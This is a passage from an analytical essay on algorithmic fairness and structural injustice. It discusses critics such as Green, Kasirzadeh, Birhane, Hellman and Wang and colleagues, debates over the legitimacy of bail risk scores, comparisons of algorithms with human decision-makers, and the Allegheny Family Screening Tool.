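Sometimes a realist will refuse to build anything. Green and Viljoen cite technology workers who opposed contracts with the US defence and homeland security departments, and thousands of computer science students who pledged in 2019 not to work for Palantir, a data analytics company, because of its work for US immigration enforcement. Green and Viljoen still see a place for formal methods, and call accuracy, efficiency and fairness necessary but insufficient. They also admit that better reasoning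 among computer scientists may do little about algorithms that serve an authoritarian government or an exploitative business. The comparison with law is weakest here, because a judge who abandons formalism can change the ruling, whereas a data scientist usually needs someone else to change the policy, as the ambulance service did.

### Escaping the conflict between metrics

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, applies this approach to the COMPAS dispute. He calls the usual method formal algorithmic fairness, because it evaluates a single decision by whether the algorithm treats like cases alike. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, also accounts for the social hierarchies behind the data and the consequences of the decision.

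His argument against the formal method is that even a perfect risk tool could be unjust. Suppose 50% of defendants in one group and 20% in another would reoffend, and the tool identifies exactly those people. The tool is then equally reliable for both groups and makes no errors in either, so the metrics no longer conflict. If the court jails everyone the tool identifies, it jails half of the first group and a fifth of the second. If segregation and underfunded schools helped cause the first group's higher rate, the court is punishing its members for conditions that others imposed on them.

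This argument depends on a real difference in offending, which the arrest data from Broward County cannot establish. Green thinks such a difference exists in the US, beyond any bias in policing, and cites national homicide statistics among other evidence. He attributes it to past and present discrimination. If he is right, cleaner data would not remove the injustice.

Green therefore proposes two kinds of reform. The relational response, which he takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow, is to reduce the hierarchy itself. For pretrial justice, this could mean wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which he says reduce crime. The structural response, drawn from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, is to make fewer high-stakes decisions or lower their stakes. Courts could detain far fewer people before trial, or offer help to those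 at high risk.

The earlier numerical example shows how each reform would affect the conflict between metrics. In it, an algorithm had a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 20% in two groups with base rates of 50% and 20%, and everyone it flagged spent a year in jail.

| | False positive rates in the two groups | Average time in jail for people who would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
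| Original example | 20% and 5% | 2.4 and 0.6 months |
| First group's base rate falls to 20% | 5% and 5% | 0.6 and 0.6 months |
| Detention lasts one month instead of twelve | 20% and 5% | 0.2 and 0.05 months |

In the second row the conflict disappears because the base rates are equal. In the third it remains, and people in the first group are still four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap in jail time shrinks from 1.8 months to about 0.15. The mathematical result holds in both cases. Green's "escape" is to change the facts that make the result matter. He says that without social hierarchies, or decisions that worsen them, the conflict would not arise or would at least be less troubling.

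Fairness metrics would also still be useful if help replaced punishment. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied allocated help, but gave Black patients too few places. When places are limited, the serious mistake is to overlook someone who needs one, and groups can differ in how often their members are overlooked.

Green breaks his approach into three steps for computer scientists. First, they ask whether the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness metrics are appropriate. Otherwise, the second step is to ask which reforms would reduce the inequality, and the third is to ask whether an algorithm could support those reforms. Green thinks pretrial risk tools fail at the third step because they make group differences in risk look natural and lend legitimacy to detention. He is more favourable to algorithms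 that clear old criminal records, including one meant to cover 500,000 records in Utah, and to an algorithm that helps keep mothers and babies in a nutrition programme.

A judge deciding a defendant's case tomorrow cannot wait for better schools, so someone still has to choose a metric for any tool the court already uses. Green accepts that each of the reforms will be incremental and that firms and officials who benefit from the formal approach will resist them. He also says that finding the right reform requires using political judgement and involving the people affected, and that his steps cannot replace either.

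In a later talk, also called *Algorithmic Realism*, Green presented the approach as a set of data science practices for promoting social justice. This suggests he does not think data scientists should simply stop their work.

### Mandy's loan

Kasirzadeh uses Mandy, the single mother priced out of her city by rising rents, to show how a fair algorithm can miss the problem. The technology company whose well-paid staff are driving up rents is also involved in the local bank's lending algorithm. Under public pressure over housing, the company decides to offer residents low-interest loans. Its in-house ethicists recommend that the algorithm satisfy equality of opportunity, a metric that in lending requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Mandy applies and receives the maximum amount, and the company announces that it has built social justice into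 automated decision-making.

Mandy faces the same rents and now has a debt as well. Kasirzadeh thinks she will probably sink further into debt instead of repaying quickly, so the loan will leave her worse off in the long run. Adjusting the algorithm to favour people like her even more wouldn't help either. Kasirzadeh concludes that the fairness of the loan matters little while the causes of the housing crisis remain. She also warns of "ethics washing", in which a company presents a small mathematical change as an answer to an ethical problem.

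However, Mandy would have had the same debt if a human loan officer had approved the loan. The mistake was to treat a shortage of affordable housing as a shortage of credit, so the case is a good reason to doubt the remedy but a weaker reason to doubt computation. The algorithm adds a metric that the company can advertise, but an invented case cannot show whether such advertising weakens public demands for cheaper housing.

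Structural injustice is supposed to arise from many people's ordinary actions, often without a culprit, yet Kasirzadeh calls the company's change to living conditions the key cause in this example. The more the example depends on one powerful company, the more a tax or a planning rule aimed at that company might achieve.

In the preprint, Kasirzadeh writes that some problems of injustice may have no distributive solution. In the published conference version, she writes more narrowly that they may have no *local* distributive solution, meaning one that concerns only what the algorithm itself allocates. Larger redistributions might therefore still solve them, such as a public programme that gave people like Mandy secure homes.

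Kasirzadeh's proposal, which she calls responsible algorithmic fairness, rests on Young's idea of shared responsibility, which is about working for change rather than finding someone to blame. How much each participant should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. The company can do much more about housing than choose the metric. Its employees have less power individually, but they benefit from the present arrangement and might act together through a union. A computer scientist should still design a fair algorithm, but as a citizen she should also work against the surrounding structural injustice.

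Kasirzadeh's proposal treats distributive and structural justice as complements. She writes that algorithms can serve "both as the exacerbating cause and the mitigating remedy" of injustice, and that some could help to repair problematic structures. To find out which ones would, she wants researchers to compare them with other remedies. She leaves the method for future work, so a city could not use her paper to decide whether to spend money on a better lending algorithm or on housing.

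Ting-An Lin and Po-Hsuan Cameron Chen also build on Young in their 2022 paper, using healthcare as their case. They argue that AI bias is a form of structural injustice that exists when AI systems interact with other social factors and make existing inequalities worse. Like Kasirzadeh, they spread responsibility for reform widely, and they make practical recommendations for people in different positions. They understand AI fairness as the pursuit of a more just society, with AI's help where appropriate.

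### Understanding before prediction

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, objects more broadly to using machine learning to sort people and predict their social outcomes. She traces the practice to a tradition, associated with Descartes and Newton, that prizes detached observation and universal rules. Her alternative is relational ethics, which begins from the idea that people become who they are, and come to know things, through their relations with others. She draws on Black feminist thought, the African philosophy of ubuntu and enactive cognitive science, which treats knowing as active engagement with the world.

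Birhane uses brief examples rather than a central case. One is a study of pedestrian-detection systems that made more errors with dark-skinned people than with light-skinned people. A designer could try to equalise the error rates, but Birhane would first ask what a system is for, who benefits and who is harmed, and would start from the needs of the people it affects worst. She argues that their experience makes them better placed than most designers to recognise the harm.

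She also rejects the idea that bias is a departure from one correct description of the world, and that a data scientist could restore that description by repairing the dataset. Even a tool with no statistical bias could be used to punish people or keep them under surveillance. *Five views on the foundations of data science* concludes from her work that data scientists should not decide alone whether to ignore bias, try to remove it or model the data as they are, because each of these choices reflects values.

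Birhane's most distinctive recommendation is to put understanding before prediction. Suppose a court's records show that people from one district often miss their hearings. A predictive tool would rate residents of that district as unreliable. Birhane would have the data scientist ask why they miss hearings, and the answer might be that no bus runs from the district to the courthouse. The two aims can work together, though. Once the court knows that transport is the problem, predicting who is likely to miss a hearing could help it allocate free rides.

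Her empirical argument is that machine learning becomes less reliable as social problems become more complex. She cites a large scientific collaboration that tested how well researchers could predict people's life outcomes. Better methods could weaken this argument, but her objection that prediction can repeat an old injustice would remain, as Green's perfect risk tool illustrates.

Birhane accepts that less biased models and more representative datasets can be part of the remedy. But she offers no list of solutions, because she thinks the demand for one leads computer scientists to dismiss any criticism that comes without a fix. The drawback is that an agency with a decision to make gets good questions but little help in settling them. She acknowledges some of this difficulty, noting that communities and designers may both be unable to see a harm that appears only as a side effect, and she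 leaves open how data workers should consult people about it.

### How far the critics go

Sina Fazelpour, Zachary Lipton and David Danks stay closest to ordinary research on algorithmic fairness. Their 2022 paper argues that the field has concentrated too much on describing an ideally fair end state. They would judge an algorithm by the path it sets a society on, including how that path develops over time and how robust it is. Two lending rules, for example, might both close a gap in credit scores within ten years, but one might first push many poor borrowers into default, a difference that comparing the end states would miss. In an earlier paper, as Weinberg summarises it, Fazelpour and Lipton had already urged researchers to start from actual injustices, their causes and who is responsible for acting on them, rather than from a picture of a perfectly just world.

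All five works go beyond reforming fairness metrics. Fazelpour and his co-authors go least far, since they mainly propose widening the analysis. Green and Viljoen also widen it, and add that it may lead to a decision not to build. Kasirzadeh, like Lin and Chen, shifts responsibility from designers to companies, institutions and citizens. Birhane goes furthest because she wants the whole field to turn away from building predictive tools, whereas Green and Viljoen would decide case by case. This ranking can change for particular tools. Green's later method leads clearly to rejecting pretrial risk scores, while Kasirzadeh does not say which algorithms should be abandoned.

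Weinberg's survey covers a larger critical literature of 58 sources published between 2015 and 2021, so it does not include the 2022 papers. She groups the criticisms into nine themes and discusses Green and Viljoen under abstraction and technological solutionism. Because she selected works presented as critiques, their number does not show how common such views are among fairness researchers.

One of her themes that get less attention in the five works is predatory inclusion, in which an attempt to improve how a system serves a marginalised group exposes that group to new harm. To train facial recognition systems to recognise people who were transitioning, researchers used transgender people's YouTube videos without their knowledge. Equal accuracy for transgender people might satisfy a fairness metric, but it would also make them easier to track.

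Another is the use of fairness research to avoid regulation. Weinberg reports a historical precedent described by Rodrigo Ochigame. When civil rights and feminist activists in the US challenged insurers for pricing policies by risk group, the industry presented fairness as a complex technical matter. The debate moved from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate. This is better evidence for the worry about political cover than Mandy's invented press release, although it concerns insurance rather than a modern algorithm.

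The critics also disagree about when computation helps. Green approves of statistical work that exposed discrimination in New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. Weinberg discusses one such study, by Sharad Goel and colleagues. They found that the stops were racially discriminatory and often lacked reasonable suspicion, and proposed simple statistical rules to direct officers towards stops likely to turn up a weapon. Weinberg values the attention to systemic discrimination but fears that the proposal could make policing look ethical while the criminalisation of poverty continued. Green thinks such research can support larger reform, whereas Weinberg thinks it may take the place of that reform. Their disagreement is largely about whether small improvements make bigger changes more or less likely, and neither has evidence that would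 settle it.

### Whose attitudes are supposed to change

Lima and colleagues attribute to these works the expectation that contextual analysis should make "individuals" more critical of computational solutions. This is defensible as a loose summary of the works' normative claim. Green and Viljoen, Birhane, and Kasirzadeh all think that attention to social context gives people reason to doubt that a technical adjustment will be enough.

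The summary is less accurate about who should be sceptical. Its word "individuals" could mean anyone, but the critics mostly want to change how computer scientists, companies and public institutions work. The summary is also too general about what these people should doubt. The critics object to treating metrics as a substitute for justice and algorithms as a substitute for reform. Someone who used Green's method to study the context carefully could become more critical of a bail algorithm and more enthusiastic about one that clears criminal records.

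Green and Viljoen, Birhane, and Kasirzadeh do not predict how members of the public would rate an algorithm after reading about injustice, and the abstracts of the other two papers do not mention public opinion. Lima and colleagues derived their own prediction from this literature, and the results of the two experiments conflict with it.

When the critics describe how people reacted to news of injustice, the reaction is often more computation. Birhane writes that research exposing algorithmic injustice raised awareness and then spurred new techniques for reducing bias. Green and Viljoen report that when a study found facial recognition less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men, the main response was to try to build less biased systems. Even in Mandy's city, public pressure over housing leads to a fairer loan algorithm. The students who refused to work for Palantir are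 a counterexample. Most of these reactions come from specialists and companies, so they are a poor guide to lay opinion, but they give no reason to expect that awareness alone will turn people against computational fixes.

Birhane's theory of knowledge is another reason to be cautious about the prediction. Following the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, she distinguishes book learning from wisdom gained from lived experience, and holds that people who have suffered an injustice are better placed to recognise it. If she is right, reading a paragraph about discrimination in a vignette experiment may have little effect on people who have never faced discrimination, and people who have faced it may learn nothing new.

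## Whether structural injustice makes an algorithm illegitimate

The normative claim that structural injustice makes an algorithm illegitimate needs its own argument, whether or not a paragraph about discrimination changes anyone's mind. The five critical works give reasons to doubt computational fixes, but some writers go further and call certain algorithms illegitimate. This charge is more serious than unfairness, and the writers who make it do not all mean the same thing by it.

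### Three complaints about one decision

Suppose a court uses a risk score to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The defendant could make three complaints, and only the third is that power was exercised illegitimately. First, he could say the score is unfair, for instance because the tool wrongly flags people in his group more often than others. Second, he could accept the score but say the decision is unjustified. If he is likely to miss his hearing only because he has no transport, a free ride would solve the problem, and jail is a poor response. Third, he could say that whoever made the decision had no right to make it, however good the score and the reasons.

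Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, separate these complaints by distinguishing who exercises power, how they exercise it and for what ends. They hold that legitimacy depends on who exercises it. A brilliant investor has no right to take over a spendthrift friend's finances, even if the friend would end up richer. Similarly, having a fair and accurate algorithm does not entitle its owner to decide anyone's bail. Conversely, a judge with legal authority can still make an unfair decision.

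Others use "legitimacy" more broadly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that an automated system cannot be legitimate unless it delivers the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, because the public has gone along with such systems on the strength of those promises. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) follow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin in using legitimacy to mean the justification for how a decision allocates opportunities. They say an algorithm has mathematical legitimacy if it is accurate on the problem as formulated, and social legitimacy if there is a good rationale for that formulation. The health algorithm that predicted costs well was mathematically legitimate, but its social legitimacy was doubtful because the programme was meant for patients with complex needs.

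Structural injustice bears most directly on whether a decision is justified. Showing that nobody had the right to make the decision requires a further argument.

### The argument in steps

Critics seldom set out the whole route from an unjust society to a case against an algorithm. Put together from their various writings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The field in which the algorithm operates is structurally unjust.
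2. The algorithm's outputs carry that injustice forward, even when they are accurate.
3. A computational fix changes the outputs and leaves the causes of the injustice in place.
4. The algorithm looks neutral, and this protects the unjust arrangement from challenge.
5. There is therefore a presumption against using the algorithm.

A presumption against using an algorithm is weaker than a ban, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm, and they may be able to meet that burden.

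The opening premise needs evidence from each field, since a difference in base rates is not enough to establish what caused it. How much evidence it needs is disputed. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, thinks that a lender or employer should act on the best evidence available, and that they have less reason for restraint the less likely it is that past injustice explains the difference. She allows that public policy may require more certainty.

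### Accurate predictions and old wrongs

An algorithm can perpetuate injustice when its data are wrong, as when arrest records reflect uneven policing. Hellman calls this accuracy-affecting injustice, and better data would reduce it. She is more interested in cases where the data accurately record the effects of an injustice, such as low earnings caused by discrimination, so cleaning the data would not remove those effects.

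One of Hellman's examples is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely than other women to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that aims only to price accurately will charge Amy more. Hellman says that the insurer compounds the injustice. She defines this as taking a prior injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting, and thereby making the harm worse. The definition also covers an employer who turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her underfunded school never taught her, even if the employer knows nothing about the school.

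Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and that other reasons can outweigh it. She thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate, and that a law may have to require this of all insurers, because rivals would otherwise undercut any insurer that did so. For Aliyah, the principle might make a difference only if her skills fell just short of another candidate's.

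Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that there is any such wrong. Suppose a state gives prisoners a personality test and refuses early release to those who seem prone to violence. One prisoner fails because childhood abuse shaped his personality. The state would use the same test even if child abuse did not exist, and it does not take advantage of the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man the same as any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, badly off and responsible for his situation. He thinks Amy's case causes unease because the insurer adds to the burdens of someone who is already badly off, and because it seems to accept the abuse by treating it as one more pricing variable.

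This matters for algorithms because many of the patterns they use would exist even in a just society, where people with criminal records would presumably still reoffend more often than others. Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. A later paper, *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, largely sides with the sceptics, arguing that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely violate some versions of Hellman's principle.

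Eidelson worries that even accurate predictions can do harm by contributing to patterned inequality, in which the people at the bottom come disproportionately from one visible group. This pattern does damage that the same amount of inequality would not do without it. Employers start to use race as a shortcut for judging skill, and people who expect to be rejected have less reason to acquire the skill. Where the group also lives apart, its members know few people who could help them find work. Stigma then makes everyone else less sympathetic to them.

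Picking the best candidates reproduces the pattern because disadvantage leaves people less prepared, and it would do so even if an employer knew for certain who would perform best. In practice, imperfect prediction makes matters significantly worse, since future high performers from a disadvantaged group tend to look less like other high performers on paper and so seem riskier to hire. But Eidelson writes that the basic problem is "not really about algorithms or even about predictions".

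The two accounts can support different decisions. Suppose a bank's strict criteria exclude most Black applicants, but relaxing them would cause many new borrowers to default and face foreclosure. On Eidelson's view, the strict criteria may be better because looser ones could deepen the pattern. Liu and colleagues use their lending model to give a similar warning. Hellman would still count it against the bank if it rejected people for the effects of past discrimination, though she could agree that avoiding foreclosure matters more.

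Her account explains why a particular applicant might feel wronged. Eidelson's is more useful for judging an algorithm, because we can estimate the algorithm's effects on the pattern without tracing the history of every applicant's credit record. His account also weakens the premise, because an accurate algorithm that allocates jobs or jail will usually perpetuate the injustice, but one that allocates help may reduce it.

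### When two applicants only look alike

A different argument starts from the principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) describe a mortgage lender whose algorithm predicts default accurately. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. Another has the same credit risk but has faced no comparable injustice. The algorithm treats the two identically because their risk is the same. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that this violates the principle, because the injustice behind the mother's risk is a morally relevant difference.

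In statistical terms, structural injustice is a confounder, a common cause that makes the information on an application correlate with the applicant's chance of default. Such correlations can be hard to spot. Formerly redlined districts (areas where discriminatory policy effectively blocked loans to Black residents) are hotter today because they have more paving and fewer trees, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature might help to predict default. A model that does not account for the injustice can keep making accurate predictions as long as the injustice continues.

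Adding a fairness metric does not solve this problem. The lender learns that two groups have similar error rates, but not how far injustice explains any applicant's score. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach fear that lenders will treat passing a fairness test as proof that they have acted justly. They say that many technical methods could be improved, and do not think that all such methods must fail.

A lender could object that the two applicants are alike in the only respect that matters to a bank, which is whether they will repay. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that the principle alone cannot determine which similarities count. They therefore need the further claim that a lender in an unjust society owes something to the people whom injustice has made risky to lend to. Even then, a bigger loan might be the wrong response, as it was for Mandy. They suggest alternatives such as a lower interest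 rate, different conditions or a referral to social services.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that users should be cautious. An official should never decide how to treat someone from an algorithm's output alone without considering whether that output settles the matter. She should ask what other options exist, what each outcome would mean for this person, and whether she has biases of her own. If she can't tell how far injustice explains a score, she should give the person the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more. This will take longer, but they think speed is worth little if it means injustice on a massive scale.

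### Treating effects and hiding causes

Adjusting a score does not change housing, schooling or policing. A food bank does not end poverty either, and few people would close one for that reason. Treating effects is objectionable only if it gets in the way of treating causes. The structural objection to adjusting scores therefore depends largely on the premise that an algorithm's neutral appearance protects the unjust arrangements around it.

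Hiring software offers some support for scepticism about computational fixes. Narayanan describes fairness work on it as "a bandage for a bandage". He argues that companies do not know how to pick good employees, that the software lets them avoid admitting this, and that a bias audit then makes the software respectable. He reports that vendors have won good publicity from such audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool gave a candidate's video a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

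But Narayanan also says it is hard to test whether small improvements hold back larger reforms. Algorithms can attract criticism as well as deflect it, because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of human decisions. The COMPAS investigation brought new attention to racial inequality in the courts, and Oregon gave up a child welfare tool after critics found racial bias in a similar one elsewhere. The premise that algorithms hold back reform holds for only some tools, so it is a poor basis for a presumption against all of them.

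Wang and colleagues reach a presumption by a different route. Their target is "predictive optimization", by which they mean using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding about that person on the basis of the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they compiled 47 examples, and they studied eight of the most consequential, including COMPAS. They checked each for seven flaws:

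- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data may differ from what matters.
- The people in the data may differ from those whom the tool will judge.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Performance may differ between groups in ways that no technical adjustment can cure.
- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the tool.

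They found some evidence of every flaw in every case. They argue that new systems of this type should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, because the flaws recur and are hard to fix through engineering. They supply 27 questions for the developer to answer.

In more than half of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw, the evidence was partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute this to secretive companies and a lack of research, and do not think it means that the evidence is weak. Their eight cases are also not a random sample. Still, a presumption needs less support than a final judgment, and developers are usually in the best position to produce the missing evidence. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, Wang and colleagues state the thesis more cautiously, writing that the flaws cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

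Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out structural objections, such as the need to overhaul criminal justice. An official can always reply that such an overhaul is not up to her, but she cannot say that about using a tool that doesn't work. This makes their case for a presumption harder to evade than the structural one, but the two cases are different, because there could be satisfactory answers to all 27 questions about a tool that still operates in a deeply unjust system.

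### Why algorithms and not judges or rules

If injustice in the background counts against an algorithm, it seems to count against every other way of deciding who gets a job or a loan. A recruiter who prefers well-schooled applicants compounds the injustice of bad schools, and so does a written rule that requires a degree. In an earlier work, *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017), Hellman takes the idea of compounding injustice from a 1969 US case about a written rule, a seniority system that kept African Americans out of a company's better-paid jobs.

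The philosophers mostly accept this. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think their reasoning extends to other procedures, though they consider algorithms an especially urgent case. Hellman thinks algorithms differ from older uses of evidence only in degree. They are right to be consistent, but their position means that structural injustice alone cannot justify singling out algorithms. Doing so requires an extra premise, and there are four plausible candidates.

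If another available way of deciding would do less to perpetuate structural injustice, that is a reason to prefer it. Wang and colleagues say that a flawed system may count as legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, either shares its flaws or does serious harm. The alternatives they suggest are simpler models, reforms that make the resource less scarce, lotteries among qualified applicants, and a return to written categories. Whether human judgement is a better alternative depends on evidence about how people actually decide.

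Scale is another consideration. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good candidates, independently of one another, all three will reject the same good candidate less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all follow the same software, they will all reject the same 20%. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. They call a decision point a severe bottleneck when it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. They would give priority to relieving severe bottlenecks even when the decisions are legitimate. But a law that every employer must follow is just as uniform, and a shared algorithm could avoid rejecting the same people every time if it included some randomness. Scale is therefore an objection to any dominant standard, algorithmic or not, and hardly an objection to a tool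 that one small firm uses.

People may also be less able to understand and challenge an algorithm. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each teenager's accident risk. The age limit was crude, but everyone could understand it and families could plan around it. A teenager rejected by the new system would not know what to do differently. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of whom could not correct the false data behind the accusations. But not every algorithm is opaque. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, in a range of tasks, formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning. The objection applies to secret or unintelligible tools, and equally to a judge who gives no reasons.

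The fourth possible premise, about authority, is the only one that leads to illegitimacy in Stone and Mittelstadt's sense. They assume that a lender or employer who already has a legitimate power to decide needs no new permission to use software. But automation can create new power. When courts adopted COMPAS, its developer Northpointe gained influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and no one had authorised this.

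Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to authorise such power. The first is consent, which requires information and a reasonable alternative, and a defendant facing a bail hearing usually has neither. The second comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought states should justify their basic institutions in terms that no reasonable person would reject. But reasonable people disagree about questions as specific as how many people it is acceptable to flag wrongly in order to catch one more offender. They have most hope for the third, democratic authorisation, in which legislatures and regulators set the limits and experts work out the details, much as governments already license insurers without setting each premium.

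Structural injustice affects an algorithm's legitimacy indirectly. Poor people have fewer alternatives, so their consent is less often valid. They also tend to have less influence over elections and legislation, so democratic decisions have less authority over them. Stone and Mittelstadt treat this as a matter of degree and think imperfect democracy still confers some legitimacy. They don't claim that democratic decisions will be just. A legislature could knowingly authorise a tool that worsens racial inequality, and that tool would be legitimate but unjust.

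### Bail risk scores

Bail is a favourable test for the argument because the stakes are high, the defendant cannot go to another court, and the algorithm imposes a burden, whereas other algorithms offer an opportunity. Wang and colleagues hold that each of these features raises the standard an algorithm has to meet.

It is plausible that US courts operate against an unjust background, although arrest data alone cannot establish this. Whether a score perpetuates the injustice depends on what the court does with it. If high scores lead to jail, people from the more heavily arrested group will lose jobs and homes more often, and patterned inequality will grow. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail made reoffending more likely, so setting high bail can help make a prediction come true. A court that used the same scores to release people it now detains would weaken the pattern,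 though some of those released would harm others.

A purely technical fix can sometimes help a great deal. The Public Safety Assessment, another US pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Suppose a certain score corresponds to a 10% chance of a violent offence in the original data and a 1% chance in a safer county. Jailing 100 people with that score would prevent about ten violent offences in the first setting and one in the second. Wang and colleagues say that this mismatch has led courts to detain too many people. Recalibrating the tool could keep people out of jail, even though it would not address the causes of crime.

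The premise about neutrality is again uncertain. A judge may use a score to avoid responsibility for a decision, and a court that can point to a validated tool may feel less pressure to change its bail rules. But the scores also gave ProPublica data it could use to measure racial disparities.

These premises don't justify a ban on risk scores, but they do justify more than caution, because the defendant stays in jail while the judge suspends belief. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's benefit of the doubt would have to mean release unless the state can show good reason for detention, and that requires a rule as well as a careful judge.

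The best-supported conclusion is that a court should use a score to detain people only if four conditions hold. A legislature or another accountable body should have approved the tool, its purpose and the cut-off, so that a vendor does not set policy by default. Someone independent should have tested the tool on local defendants. Defendants should be able to see and correct the data about them, which Wang and colleagues say defendants cannot do with COMPAS. And the court should have compared the tool with other measures, such as helping defendants get to hearings or presuming release for minor charges.

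A ban would follow from a different premise, that the state may not jail people for what they might do. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would be just if it showed no racial disparity, and notes a long-standing argument that preventive detention fails to respect people as responsible agents, but he does not take a side. If the argument is right, abolishing the software would not be enough, because a judge who jailed the same defendants on a hunch would wrong them in the same way.

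## Comparing algorithms with the human decisions they replace

Showing that an algorithm is unjust does not show that a court should do without it, because the people who would otherwise decide have often decided badly. Defenders of algorithms have centred their case on this comparison between algorithms and people. Researchers have since tested parts of the comparison in child-protection agencies, and Amsterdam tested it in its welfare office.

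### The argument from inspection

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, start from how hard it is to prove discrimination under US law. If a firm hires fewer women than men, a court has to find out why. The managers may lie about their reasons or may not know them, since psychologists have found that people often make up plausible reasons for a choice afterwards. The court also cannot rerun a job interview with only the applicant's sex changed.

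Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people tend to treat as one. The "trainer" searches past records for the rule that best serves some objective, such as predicting a salesperson's revenue. The "screener" is the resulting rule, which scores new applicants. An investigator can give the screener the same application twice with one detail changed, check which objective the designers chose, and examine the records they used. She may find that a gap in hiring comes from a bad objective (as with the health algorithm that predicted cost), from the choice of inputs, or from a screener that serves its objective poorly. If none of these explains the gap, its cause lies outside the decision, for example in unequal schools.

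All this depends on firms keeping the records and handing them over. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both, and they warn that without such rules discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Some of the critics' evidence against algorithms also counts against the human decisions that algorithms replace. If recruiters' past choices have biased a hiring algorithm, giving the job back to the recruiters would not remove the bias. An algorithm might even correct for human bias. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendations for Black students than for equally able white students. If the letters for Black students score one point too low on a ten-point scale, an algorithm without data on race would still treat every 7 alike. With that data, it may learn from past college grades that Black students with a 7 do as well as white students with an 8,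 and raise its predictions for Black students. This correction is legally difficult because anti-discrimination law often aims to stop decision-makers from considering race at all.

Better prediction can also help a disadvantaged group without any attention to fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on bail in New York, where an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten of those in jail. If that proportion stayed the same, a jail population of 1,000 would fall to 580, and 378 of the 420 people spared would be Black or Hispanic, a benefit that the jail's racial make-up alone would not show.

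However, the argument works best against injustice that comes from the decision-makers themselves. If applicants like Hellman's Aliyah lose out because their schools were underfunded, an investigator using Kleinberg and colleagues' method would trace the gap to the schools and might clear the algorithm of discrimination. That is a reasonable result in a discrimination case, but it leaves in place the disadvantage that structural critics object to.

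### The option that the comparison leaves out

Critics reply that comparing a judge with an algorithm leaves out reforms like those Green proposes for bail, which change the policy or its funding rather than who makes the decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues discuss one alternative to using biased data, which is to use none of it. They object that a mortgage lender who knew nothing of a borrower's income, assets or repayment history would have no basis for judging risk. This is a good reply to someone who wants lenders to decide without this information, but it doesn't address the view that people like Mandy need cheaper housing more than a better lending decision.

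Comparing an algorithm only with current staff leaves out other reforms, which matters only if the agency could afford one of them and has the power to adopt it. In an invented example, a welfare office wrongly investigates 100 families a year. An algorithm would reduce this to 80, and a clearer application form would reduce it to 40. If the office can afford only one and never considers the form, it will buy the algorithm and wrongly investigate 40 more families a year than if it had rewritten the form. But if national law fixes the form, the office should probably choose the algorithm. Critics rarely show that a particular agency has another reform it could afford and adopt, and evaluators of algorithms rarely check.

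### Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence comparing algorithms with human decisions comes from child protection. US agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and staff have minutes to decide which families to investigate, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). If they miss a case, a child can die, but a needless investigation can be traumatic, and any investigation may end with a child in foster care.

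Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse, so the tool affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. It uses county records about a family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The first version scored the likelihood of a new report within two years if the county did not investigate, and of a foster care placement within two years if it did, and showed staff the higher score. Staff decide whether to investigate, but the default for the highest scores is to investigate, which a supervisor can override. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

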